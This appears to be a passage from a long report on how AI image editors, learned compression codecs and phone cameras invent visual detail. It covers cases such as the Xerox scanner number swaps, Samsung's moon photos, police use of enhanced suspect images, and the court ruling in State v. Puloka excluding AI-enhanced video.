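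Patients are easy to tell apart on chest X-rays because the skeleton and the outline of the heart vary visibly. Their retinal scans differ more subtly, such as in the thickness of each layer and the position of blood vessels. The disease alters several layers at once, so an edit that simulates it can easily disturb these differences.

The team compared three methods. SDEdit adds noise to the original scan and then removes it, guided by a new description. More noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the original. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses information from a reconstruction of the original scan to keep the edited scan close to the original. InstructPix2Pix learned from pairs of real scans of the same patient at different times.

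Four clinically trained readers each judged whether 240 pairs of scans showed the same eye. Sixty pairs were real scans, and 60 tested each of three editing methods. Half of each set showed the same eye and half showed different eyes, and the readers did not know which method had produced a scan. When the researchers tuned SDEdit only for realism and successful editing, readers judged its edited scans to show a different eye more often than the same one. With the other two methods, readers did about as well as with real pairs.

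An automated same-eye test supported the readers' judgments. Using less noise also reduced the damage, improving the identity measures with little loss of realism or measured editing success.

However, the measure of editing success was weak because it relied on an automated classifier of disease stage with an F1 score of only 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Also, only 26 per cent of the test cases involved a change of stage. In the rest, a method that hardly altered the scan could preserve the eye and still match the intended stage, much as FLUX 3 did with the facelifts. Posada and colleagues give good evidence that a realistic edit can lose the patient's identity, but weaker evidence that preserving it barely reduces editing success.

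### Objects that the prompt kept out of the scene

Unrequested objects also appear when a system generates a picture from text alone. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studies prompts that mention something without placing it in the scene. For instance, a prompt about a child who wishes for a puppy might produce a picture that includes a puppy.

The study collected 698 prompts, each naming an object that systems tend to draw by mistake. Some prompts deny that the object is there. Others mention it as part of a thought or a figure of speech, or in a way that depends on point of view. Annotators wrote all but the denials by hand and generated three images for each with Google's Gemini. They kept a prompt only if at least one image contained the unwanted object and a second review confirmed this. The error occurs with many everyday descriptions, but the collection can't be used to estimate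 how common it is in ordinary use, because the annotators discarded prompts that didn't produce it.

New objects can appear in a video without being errors. *HALLELUAI* (2026), which checks videos generated from a single photograph, separates objects that enter the frame naturally from those that come into view when the camera moves and those that appear abruptly. A car that drives in from the left is believable, unlike one that suddenly appears in the middle of the road. But the photograph supports neither car, so the believable one is more likely to mislead a viewer.

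*Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) counts vehicles that appear, disappear, merge or split in both generated and real traffic videos. It also reports the counts excluding the outer 10 per cent of the frame, where real vehicles often enter and leave.

### Pasting the original back

The most direct remedy is to keep only the part of the output that was supposed to change. Ilyosbekov's version works on the user's own computer, so it does not require access to the editor's internals:

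1. Software finds landmarks on the face and draws a mask around the jaw and neck, or around the nose.
2. It shifts and scales the editor's output to line up with the original.
3. It combines the two pictures with the formula *output* = *x*(1 − *w*) + *ew*.

In this formula, *x* is the original, *e* is the aligned edit and *w* is the mask's weight at each pixel. The weight is 0 outside the mask, 1 well inside it and between 0 and 1 near the edge, which softens the join.

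Across the five editors, masking reduced the median colour change in the protected area from 3.14 to 0.04. This is true almost by definition, since the software copies the protected pixels from the original. The change in the target area fell only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.1. The median identity score barely improved, from 0.803 to 0.820, and some of that gain also comes from copied pixels. Masking removes stray changes outside the mask, but any identity drift inside it remains.

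The method has other drawbacks. When an editor narrowed the jaw, the old outline sometimes showed through faintly. On faces turned too far to the side, early versions pasted a translucent second nose onto the cheek, so the final version returns the unmasked edit for those pictures. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) reports a similar problem with editors that shift the viewpoint. When its method preserves parts of the old layout in a picture with a new one, the results look like badly stitched photographs.

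A gentler approach pulls the unedited areas towards the original while the editor is still generating the picture. *SR-Edit* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it may protect those areas slightly less well than replacing them outright. The method can also blend old and new content, as it did with one request to replace a wooden cabin with a tent.

Software can also restore every pixel that barely changed, without using a mask. Zhao and colleagues tested this method, which comes from the editor Emu Edit. In five-edit sessions of mostly local changes, it raised Qwen-Image-Edit's success rate from 24 to 49 per cent. In ten-edit sessions that also included changes of style or lighting, the rate rose only from 3 to 13 per cent, because a global edit leaves few pixels to restore. The method also reverses only small changes, on the assumption that large ones are intended, so it would keep a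 background face that the model had completely redrawn by mistake.

Masking is most useful when the user can specify in advance where the change should go. If the police officer in Westbrook had pasted only the badge into the original photograph, the drug packets outside the pasted area would have stayed as the camera recorded them.

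## Compression and cameras that rebuild the picture

People can paste the original back only if they still have it. Compression often discards it, and some phones run a generative model when they take a photograph. Invented detail can therefore enter a picture that nobody chose to edit.

### How a learned codec works

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compare learned codecs with JPEG, for decades the most popular way to compress photographs at some loss of detail. Both compress in three steps:

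1. **Transform.** JPEG cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of fixed coarse and fine patterns. A learned encoder uses a neural network to turn the picture into a latent.
2. **Quantisation.** Both round the resulting numbers, which permanently discards information. JPEG might divide a pattern's strength of 37 by 16 and store the result as 2, which the decoder turns back into 32.
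3. **Entropy coding.** Both write common values with few bits and rare values with more, which loses nothing. A learned codec uses a second network to predict which values are common.

JPEG reverses these steps to rebuild the picture. When the file is very small, rounding has removed most of the fine patterns, so the blocks become visible and small print blurs. The decoders that Hofer and Böhme studied most closely are generative networks, a GAN in the codec HiFiC and a diffusion model in CDC. They use the latent as a guide and produce a clean picture that fits it. During training, the developers penalise large files, pixel errors and differences in appearance. The more weight they give to appearance, the more freedom the decoder has to make up details.

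HiFiC compressed one photograph from 4.1 megabytes to 159 kilobytes and changed a printed number in it from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Both wrong digits were sharp, and Google's text recognition software read them the same way people did. A JPEG of almost the same size left the number hard to read, so a viewer would know not to rely on it.

The uncompressed photograph contained the right digits, unlike a blurred CCTV picture. The codec lost them because it used too few bits to encode them, so a larger file could have preserved them.

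### Types of miscompression

Hofer and Böhme call such an error a *miscompression*. Their test is whether a person would describe the relevant part of the picture differently in the original and the rebuilt version. The test applies to small details as well as whole pictures, because investigators often need something in the background. When a photograph helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, he took up just 0.2 per cent of its pixels.

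They sort miscompressions into three types, which can occur together:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights no longer look lit; the people in a park disappear |
| Geometry | Position, angle, size or outline | A leaf looks like a crack in the floor; a person's nose and chin point in a different direction |
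| Shape | The contour of an object | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; a green arrow on a traffic light becomes a round green light |

A separate flag, *symbol*, marks errors that affect anything with an agreed meaning, such as a letter, road sign, logo or wedding ring. The flag indicates how serious the consequences could be. Mistaking a leaf for a crack is probably harmless, but a driver who sees a round green light instead of an arrow may think that every direction is open. In another example, a piece of jewellery vanished from the image of the person wearing it.

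Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 rebuilt images by eye and found miscompressions with all five codecs they tried. The errors usually affected small details, and pictures of one large object against a plain background were less susceptible. CDC is safer than HiFiC for text because it tended to damage text so visibly that nobody would misread it. They did not count errors systematically, so the study does not show how common miscompressions are.

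One of their proposed remedies is to look for errors during compression, while the original is still available. Software could rebuild the picture immediately, compare it with the original and use more bits wherever the meaning had changed. Automatic comparison is not yet dependable, though. Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe original and rebuilt pictures. For a church tower, it mentioned the cross in the original but not in the rebuilt version, where the cross had disappeared. But its descriptions of a digital watch did not differ, although the rebuilt watch appeared to be switched off.

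### The Xerox scanners

Software can substitute believable details without a neural network. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and found that some room sizes had changed in the copy. The original areas were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, according to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013). The false numbers were easy to read, and Kriesel and his colleagues noticed them only because the copy showed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14.

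Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* also describes a cost table in which 65 became 85. The error stood out because the costs should have been in ascending order. The machine had replaced one small piece of the image with another. It had not misread the digits as text, because Kriesel had switched off text recognition.

The scanners saved space by cutting each page into segments and grouping those that looked alike. They stored one segment from each group and reused it in place of the others. If the matching was too loose, a 6 could end up in a group of 8s and come out as an 8. The substituted characters came from elsewhere on the same page, whereas a learned codec fills gaps with patterns from its training pictures.

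Lossless compression can use the same grouping safely if it also stores the difference between each segment and its substitute. Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, but he concluded that the machines did not store this difference. When he tested Xerox's patch, the software no longer matched patterns at all and the errors were gone, which supports the explanation.

Xerox first said that its factory settings prevented the problem. Kriesel then reproduced it with those settings, and Xerox confirmed that a bug about eight years old could alter numbers in every compression mode. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch.

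Scanning a page twice would not reliably have exposed the bug. One of Kriesel's machines, a WorkCentre 7556, made different errors each time, but a WorkCentre 7535 always made the same ones. Kriesel says nobody can prove from an affected scan alone which characters were on the paper, though other evidence can sometimes confirm a figure, such as a column that still adds up. He concludes that such scans have no legal value, but calls his own legal analysis amateurish. He reports that in 2015 Germany's federal IT security office banned JBIG2, the image format involved, for archiving.

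### Bitrate, accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli, whose earlier theorem covers the tradeoff between accuracy and realism, extended it to compression in 2019. The resulting *rate-distortion-perception tradeoff* adds the number of bits in the file:

*R*(*D*, *P*) = the lowest bitrate that keeps distortion at or below *D* and the gap between outputs and real images at or below *P*

Allowing more distortion or less realism can lower the required bitrate but never raise it. At a fixed bitrate, making an image more realistic may make it less accurate.

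Suppose a picture consists of many of the 2×2 blocks from the earlier sections, each equally likely to be dark on the left or dark on the right. One bit identifies each block. A simple codec with fewer bits than blocks could send that bit for only some of the blocks and either show the rest as flat grey or guess their patterns at random.

| Average bits per block | Mean squared error, rest shown as grey | Mean squared error, rest guessed |
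|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0 | 3,600 | 7,200 |

At half a bit per block, the viewer can see exactly where information is missing in the grey version. In the guessed version, every block looks real, but a quarter are wrong. Better codes can reduce the errors in the middle row.

The same problem occurs in real codecs when the file is very small. *SDGIC* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls it *semantic ambiguity*, meaning that several believable pictures fit the same short code. A caption can name the objects in a scene but not specify their colours or positions, and an outline gives the positions but not the textures. The paper's codec therefore sends a short caption, a heavily compressed picture and extra data intended to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

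### What happens as the bitrate nears zero

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, adapted existing generative codecs to bitrates below their normal range. Objects became deformed or disappeared, and scenes stopped making sense, a failure they call *semantic collapse*. The decoders did not produce convincing pictures of something else, though in principle a decoder that receives almost no information could.

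They identify two contributing factors. First, developers usually train codecs to reduce pixel errors and differences in appearance, and at very low bitrates these goals increasingly conflict with keeping objects recognisable. Second, many codecs run their diffusion models on pixels, or on latents designed to reproduce pixels, and both retained meaning less efficiently than latents from a network that had learned to represent what pictures show.

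The team used such latents in a new codec, RAE-CoD, which can compress a 256×256-pixel colour picture from about 1.6 million bits to 16. Sixteen bits can encode only 65,536 different messages, so enormous numbers of photographs must share the same message.

An AI model scored the rebuilt pictures from 0 to 100 on three questions:

| Score | Range as the bitrate fell |
|---|---|
| Can the viewer recognise what the picture shows? | 86.7 to 87.2 |
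| Do the recognisable things look natural and intact? | 69.2 to 70.7 |
| Does the picture keep the meaning of the original? | 61.5 down to 17.2 |

Zhang and colleagues designed RAE-CoD to behave this way, which suits uses where any attractive picture of roughly the right kind will do. When someone needs a record of the scene, this failure is worse than semantic collapse, because semantic collapse looks wrong, whereas RAE-CoD's least faithful pictures look about as good as its most faithful ones. With the 16-bit version, changing only the decoder's random noise could replace an object or rearrange the scene. Adding about four bits made the content more stable.

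These tests used extreme compression. The files in the main comparison had at most about 0.008 bits per pixel, whereas HiFiC changed the printed number at 0.46, almost 60 times as many. The tests also used small pictures and relied partly on an AI judge, so they show what happens when the tradeoff is pushed this far rather than the quality of ordinary files. Hofer and Böhme's examples are the more relevant warning for everyday use.

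### Samsung's moon photographs

In March 2023 a Reddit user shrank a picture of the moon to 170×170 pixels, blurred it and displayed it on a monitor. Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) reports that a Samsung Galaxy phone pointed at the screen produced a detailed moon. The blurred picture did not contain that detail, so the camera could not have recorded it.

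However, Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its reviewer and more than half a dozen colleagues tried to repeat the test with the same picture, but their moons stayed blurred. The Reddit result therefore remains unconfirmed, though the reviewer suggested that differences in software, lighting or the monitor might explain the discrepancy.

Samsung says its Scene Optimiser recognises the moon, merges more than ten frames and then uses a trained network to remove noise and enhance details. The company denied overlaying another image on the photograph, according to TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake*.

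That denial does not rule out invented detail, because a network trained on many moon photographs can reproduce familiar craters without pasting in a stored picture. The same side of the moon always faces the Earth, so these details would usually be right even if the sensor had not recorded them. Samsung also says it is working to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it, which suggests the function could sometimes respond to a picture, as the Reddit user claimed.

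Other subjects are less predictable than the moon. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) describes another user's zoomed photograph of a distant building, in which Korean or Chinese characters seemed to have replaced the windows. The software may have turned a row of small dark shapes into writing.

### Generative zoom on Pixel phones

At high zoom, the Pixel 10 Pro runs a diffusion model to "extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture", as Google acknowledges in *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*. The feature, first called Pro Res Zoom and now Pro Zoom, reaches 100× on that phone. In *The Pixel 11 series*, Boone and Rathi (2026) announced 120× for the Pixel 11 Pro, which went on sale in August 2026.

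The Pixel 11 Pro has a 48-megapixel telephoto camera. If the phone crops a 120× picture from that camera's 5× view, the crop is 1/24 of the full frame's width and height, so it covers only about 83,000 of the sensor's pixels, or 0.17 per cent. Merging several frames may recover more information, but much of the fine detail in a large, sharp picture has to come from the model.

The results depend on the subject. Android Authority's *Here are the 20 best and worst 100x zoom photos we took* (2025) praised a clock face, brickwork and the scaffolding behind a large sign. But the name on a ship, the *Spirit of Baltimore*, looked like Cyrillic, and a symbol on a signpost resembled a bear riding a bicycle. Google does not apply the diffusion model to people, which reduces the risk of a changed face but left pedestrians looking less sharp than the bricks around them.

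Reviews like this are better at finding ugly errors than believable ones. The reviewer judged the bricks accurate "as far as I can tell", but would have said the same of a tidy row of bricks that was wrong. Only a closer photograph could show whether the bricks were accurate.

Some users already treat reconstructed pictures as evidence. A writer for the retailer Galaxus's magazine wanted to know whether something on a mountain in Crete was a ruin. The Pixel's 100× picture showed a tree, and the writer called this a definite answer. The writer may well be right, because the sensor recorded some shape and colour, but the sharpness the phone added is not further evidence that the object was a tree.

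### When there is no original to check

The original-image rule for facial recognition is easy to follow when someone sharpens a saved photograph and keeps the old file. But when a camera or codec does the reconstruction, only some products keep an untouched version.

For *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), Android Authority was able to compare the phone's pictures before and after enhancement. A stain on a hotel wall appeared in both versions of one picture. In another, a Pepsi logo was pixelated but roughly correct before enhancement and warped afterwards. Google also labels the enhanced photographs as AI-processed. Samsung users can turn off Scene Optimiser, but they must do so before taking the photograph.

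With a learned codec, even the first file an investigator receives may be a reconstruction. Comparing an enlarged print with that file would not reveal a digit that the codec had already changed. Rebuilding the picture several times with different random noise may not expose the error either, because Hofer and Böhme still found miscompressions when they varied the noise in CDC.

In 2024 they judged learned compression unready for public surveillance and autonomous driving, because they thought the risk of wrongful convictions and fatal accidents outweighed any saving in bandwidth. They were concerned that the case for JPEG AI, a learned compression standard then in preparation, prominently mentioned both uses. For less critical uses, they recommended recording in the file that a learned codec produced it. An investigator who saw such a note would know to be careful with a number plate, but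 could not use the note to recover the digits the camera originally recorded.

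## Enhanced images in police work, news and court

Police can use an enhanced picture as a lead, in an appeal to the public or as evidence at trial. The harm a false detail can do and the chance that someone will catch it depend on the use.

| Use | Who relies on the picture | What a false detail can do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative lead | Detectives | Point to the wrong person, or away from the right one | Other evidence, if detectives look for it before they act |
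| Public appeal | Anyone who sees the post | Bring false tips, harm a lookalike, or stop people recognising the suspect | Commenters who notice errors, often after the picture has spread |
| Evidence at trial | Judge and jury | Help to convict or acquit wrongly | Objections, expert testimony and cross-examination, if the other side knows about the processing |

### Pictures that police publish

In Leesburg, Virginia, a robber at a tobacco shop showed the clerk a gun, demanded money and ran. Police learned from witness statements and the best picture from the shop's cameras, which was grainy, that he wore a Ravens sweatshirt with a "five" on it. Kaplan reports in *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect in Leesburg tobacco shop* that police used ChatGPT to produce a clearer picture of the clothing and posted it. They deliberately cropped out the face and said the picture would not be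 evidence in the case.

Cropping kept the public from seeing an invented face, but the sweatshirt was still ChatGPT's rendering. Police had a basis for the team and number, but ChatGPT may have had to guess the lettering or exact shade, so someone who knew the real sweatshirt might not have recognised it in the picture. Kaplan reports no harm, tip or arrest resulting from the appeal.

Police in League City, Texas, arrested a woman accused of organised retail theft and later found that her booking photograph was blurry. According to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*, officers used a design platform with AI features to make it clearer, then published it in a press release and on social media. The department said it had not meant to alter her appearance. It had no formal policy on AI, and it promised to review its practices and make sure that officers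 take clear mugshots.

Police1 does not say which of the woman's features changed and reports no harm to her. Police already knew who she was, so the altered face was unlikely to lead them to someone else, but it could have given the public a false idea of what she looks like. The risk of misidentification would be greater if such a picture replaced the original in a mugshot gallery, because later searches would compare other people's faces with a partly invented one.

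Investigators in Martin County, North Carolina, used AI to clarify a blurry image after a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway, and posted it to help identify the people involved. Sheriff Drew Robinson took the picture down in September 2026 and ended the use of AI enhancement for suspect photographs. He said the software was not completely reliable and could misrepresent people, according to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*. The report does not describe what the software changed or mention any misidentification.

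The Martin County picture was potentially the most dangerous of the three because it was meant to help people recognise someone. The lack of reported harm is only mildly reassuring. Reporters would rarely hear about a false tip that detectives discarded, and nobody would know to report a missed identification if the picture no longer looked like the suspect.

An altered picture can also make people doubt real evidence. In the Arkansas case described earlier, where AI tidied a patrol room and changed the items on the table, commenters questioned whether the arrest had happened. Putman reports that the sheriff's office had to state that the drugs, guns and money were real.

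AI pictures are easier to defend in a search for a missing person. The sheriff of Chaffee County, Colorado, released one of Kaden Sites, a 27-year-old hunter who had disappeared near Mount Shavano. It combined what searchers knew of his clothing, rifle and binocular pack. Denver7's *An AI image is being used in the search* reports that the sheriff had the family's permission and disclosed that the picture was AI-generated. Searchers knew Sites's name and had real photographs of him, so an error in the picture could waste their time but was unlikely to make anyone a suspect. The sheriff said he would not use AI in criminal investigations or on images of evidence.

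### The enhanced still of Alex Pretti's shooting

In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed it, but the video was blurry at the crucial moment. Someone enhanced a frame with AI, and people shared the result thousands of times.

According to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), the general shapes matched the real video but several details did not:

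- A kneeling agent had no head and no visible hands. Another agent's hand, holding a gun, was where the head should have been.
- A leg had merged with a gun on the ground.
- The sole of a man's boot, in the bottom left corner, had become something like a jagged rock or a block of muddy ice.

A missing head is easy to see once someone points it out, but the picture convinced many people, including the former Sky News presenter Kay Burley, who called it "deeply troubling". Viewers probably do not check an image of a shooting for anatomical errors.

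The dispute over the shooting depended on the kind of small detail that enhancement can change, namely whether Pretti was holding a gun. The Homeland Security Secretary reportedly said that he had been "brandishing" one, while local authorities said that agents had already taken his legally registered firearm when they shot him. In *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance*, a column on documentary film-making, anlen and Cizek write that the enhanced picture led some people to see a gun in Pretti's hand when he was holding a phone. They do not say how many people made this mistake, and Full Fact does not mention it, so it is less well documented than the missing body parts.

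The same column describes an enhanced still of Ghislaine Maxwell, taken from a poor-quality video of her deposition shot from a distance. Social media users compared it with other photographs and claimed that differences in the face proved the woman was someone else. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, attributed the differences to invented detail and optical distortion. The users' comparison broke the rule in the document hosted by NIST that only the original image should be used to compare faces.

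### The argument for enhanced video in court

The case for showing enhanced video to a jury has three premises:

1. Enhancement only clarifies what the camera recorded.
2. The method is reliable.
3. Jurors can weigh the result themselves, with the original video and both sides' experts to help them.

A Washington State court heard a version of this argument in *State of Washington v. Puloka*. The state had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder after a 2021 shooting outside a Seattle bar. A bystander's iPhone video of about ten seconds of the shooting was already in evidence. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, Puloka claimed self-defence and said the video would show him trying to calm the situation. His lawyers wanted the jury to see a version enhanced with Topaz Video AI and processed further in Adobe Premiere Pro.

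On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version.

#### Does enhancement only clarify?

The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. He testified that the original was fuzzy, with blocky edges, and that Topaz had added sharpness and definition and smoothed the edges.

The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said objects in the enhanced video had not kept their original shapes and colours. Topaz had also multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed.

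The altered shapes are a better argument than the pixel count, which would be the same for methods that forensic analysts accept. Any program that enlarges a picture four times in each direction has to supply 15 of every 16 pixels, but programs differ in how they choose the values. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 40 and 160, *nearest neighbour*, a method that Fredericks approved of, copies each value into a 4×4 square. *Bilinear* enlargement, another accepted method, changes the brightness gradually from one value to the other. Both follow a fixed formula that uses only the recorded pixels. A trained network might turn the same two values into the edge of a sleeve or of a gun, depending on what its training pictures contained.

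Fredericks also objected that Topaz had removed artefacts such as blocky edges, which show an analyst where compression has discarded detail. Compressed video stores some frames in full and the others as differences from earlier or later frames. In the enhanced version, an analyst could no longer tell the two kinds apart, and so could not judge how much of a given frame had been carried over from its neighbours.

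Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, which makes the software, does not support the first premise either. He told anlen and Cizek that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it, and he advised caution with forensic material.

#### Is the method reliable?

Washington courts apply the standard from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Anyone who offers evidence from a novel scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. McCullough ruled that AI enhancement was novel in a criminal trial, so the defence had to show that it was generally accepted.

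The ruling then depended largely on which community counted as relevant. McCullough chose forensic video analysts. Had he chosen film-makers and video producers, who use these tools widely, he might have found general acceptance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed Topaz's enhancement tools, could not reproduce their results and did not generally accept them. The defence had offered no article or appellate decision in favour of such video.

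Racherbaeumer's testimony made the defence's task harder. He did not know which videos the developers had used to train the software or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". Even if the software was not generative, it could have added false edges, because networks trained only for accuracy can also do so.

The court's tests are sensible, but none measures accuracy directly. A reproducible method can repeat the same mistake every time, as one of Kriesel's Xerox scanners did. General acceptance shows that experts trust a method, but they may have trusted it before anyone tested it properly. A more direct test would be to enhance degraded videos that have a good original, with light and blur similar to the footage in evidence, and count how often important details come out wrong. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch advises defence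 lawyers to demand such tests, along with the software version, the settings and any other attempts at enhancement.

McCullough ruled on evidence from an expert who could not explain the tool. A developer with published error rates and a forensic analyst as its witness would have a better chance of persuading a court. It would probably have to test each version of the tool separately, because a new version may invent different details.

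#### Can the jury weigh it?

This is the most persuasive premise, because courts often let jurors hear disputed expert evidence. Puloka's jurors would have had the original video for comparison, and Fredericks could have told them what Topaz had changed. Excluding the enhanced video also limited what Puloka, who faced three murder charges, could show in his defence.

Comparing an enhanced image with the original helps least when the original is badly blurred, which is also when the enhanced version would matter most. If the original is too blurred to show someone's hands, viewers can't use it to check whether the enhanced hands are in the right place.

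McCullough also found the video inadmissible under two Washington rules of evidence. Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He warned of "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues* reports that he also feared a "trial within a trial" about the software's reliability.

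In a University of Colorado Boulder news article (2025), Ristovska, who researches video evidence, gives another reason for doubt, saying that people will trust a facial match made from a poor image if AI has processed it. This is an expert's opinion about facial recognition, and McCullough's concern about confusion was also a prediction. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if it showed mock jurors either version of the same video, with or without an expert's warning.

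The trial used the original video, and the defence's other expert could still base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June. The verdict does not show whether the enhanced version was accurate or would have helped him.

### After Puloka

A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but *Puloka* has been influential because there are so few other rulings on the question. Resch called it the leading decision in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*. No appellate court had reversed it, and no published US decision had approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. Published decisions are an incomplete record, because many trial judges rule on exhibits without issuing a written opinion, and some juries may have seen enhanced video that nobody objected to.

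A party could also try to avoid the reliability test by calling the enhanced video a duplicate. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, courts generally admit a duplicate as readily as the original, but it must accurately reproduce the original. Resch argues that a video full of predicted detail doesn't meet this definition and should count as a reconstruction. The party offering it would then have to defend the method, or offer the video as a visual aid and show that it fairly represents the event.

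Resch had prosecution exhibits in mind, but in *Puloka* the defence offered the enhanced video and the prosecution objected. A strict rule therefore protects some defendants and restricts the evidence others can offer. Ristovska told the University of Colorado Boulder that AI enhancement could worsen existing inequalities in access to justice. Requiring validation could have a similar effect if only wealthy parties can afford the experts.

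#### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have considered a rule for evidence of this kind but have not adopted one. If an expert witness relies on AI, Federal Rule 702 already requires the method to be reliable. The requirements are less clear when a party offers the output without a witness, or through one who merely "pressed the button" (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

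The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish this draft for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.

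The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. The main disagreements were these:

- **Whether courts need the rule yet.** The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Department of Justice considered Rule 702 sufficient and the problem speculative.
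- **How much it should cover.** Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would hold up routine evidence such as surveillance footage and location data.
- **Whether an expert should always be necessary.** Some commenters said yes, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it for further study. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

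The redraft would not have changed *Puloka*, even in a federal court, because Puloka's lawyers called an expert. It might apply when a police officer enhances a video and shows it to the jury but can't explain the software. But it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness, so lawyers could argue that an enhanced frame is just a photograph. Resch considers it a reconstruction that needs an expert.

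Another difficulty is that the rule would apply only when a party acknowledges using AI. The surveillance cameras described earlier enhance faces automatically, so a party offering their footage might not know that AI was used. A separate proposal, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes and is poorly suited to footage that nobody intended to falsify.

The committee held expert panels on both proposals in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, and the committee appeared split. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

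A survey by the Federal Judicial Center has given the committee a reason to wait. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had handled a case in which a party challenged evidence as a deepfake. This figure doesn't measure how often enhanced pictures reach court, because a party can offer one without faking anything and the other side may never challenge it.

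Until the rules change, someone who offers AI output as evidence without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). An enhanced video could therefore face less scrutiny if no expert explains it.

### The case for use as a lead

The best argument for enhancing images in police work is that they can provide leads. Detectives routinely follow weak clues, such as anonymous tips and uncertain memories, because they can check them before acting. Refusing to use a blurred picture can also leave a robber free. In the CCTV tests described earlier, some programs slightly improved identification, so an enhanced picture could produce a correct candidate when the original did not.

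The risk depends on whether detectives check the lead. A University of Colorado Boulder article cites a Washington Post investigation that found police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software identified them. The article does not say that enhanced images were involved, but the arrests show how quickly a software match can lead to an accusation.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US body whose members include law enforcement agencies, published general advice on AI and video in January 2021. Version 1.0 of SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis* predates today's image editors and does not cover enhancement specifically, but its advice on policy, corroboration, validation and record-keeping applies well to it. Together with the cases above, it suggests five safeguards:

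1. **Write the policy first.** It should say who may enhance a picture and for what purpose. League City had no such policy.
2. **Limit the picture to the feature in question.** If the clue is a sweatshirt, crop out the face, as Leesburg did.
3. **Keep the original, and search with it too.** The original-image rule applies to every candidate.
4. **Find independent evidence before making an arrest.** Phone records or a recovered weapon would qualify. A witness who picks out the suspect after seeing the enhanced picture would not, because the witness may be recognising the software's invention.
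5. **Record the processing and disclose it.** The record should include the tool, its version, the settings and every output, including those that detectives rejected.

Police may be most tempted to skip the fifth safeguard, since they do not plan to show the picture in court. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that AI processing can produce a lead and then be left out of both the police report and the prosecution's disclosure to the defence. A defence lawyer who does not know about the enhanced picture cannot ask whether a witness saw it before identifying the defendant.

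## Satellite and military imagery

An analyst who studies a foreign airfield, or an official who checks thousands of farms, may have little evidence except overhead images. Sharp satellite images are expensive and often infrequent, so both have a reason to sharpen cheaper, coarser ones. If the result is doubtful, they may have little to check it against, whereas a detective with a doubtful enhanced picture can look for witnesses or phone records.

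### How many pixels a vehicle covers

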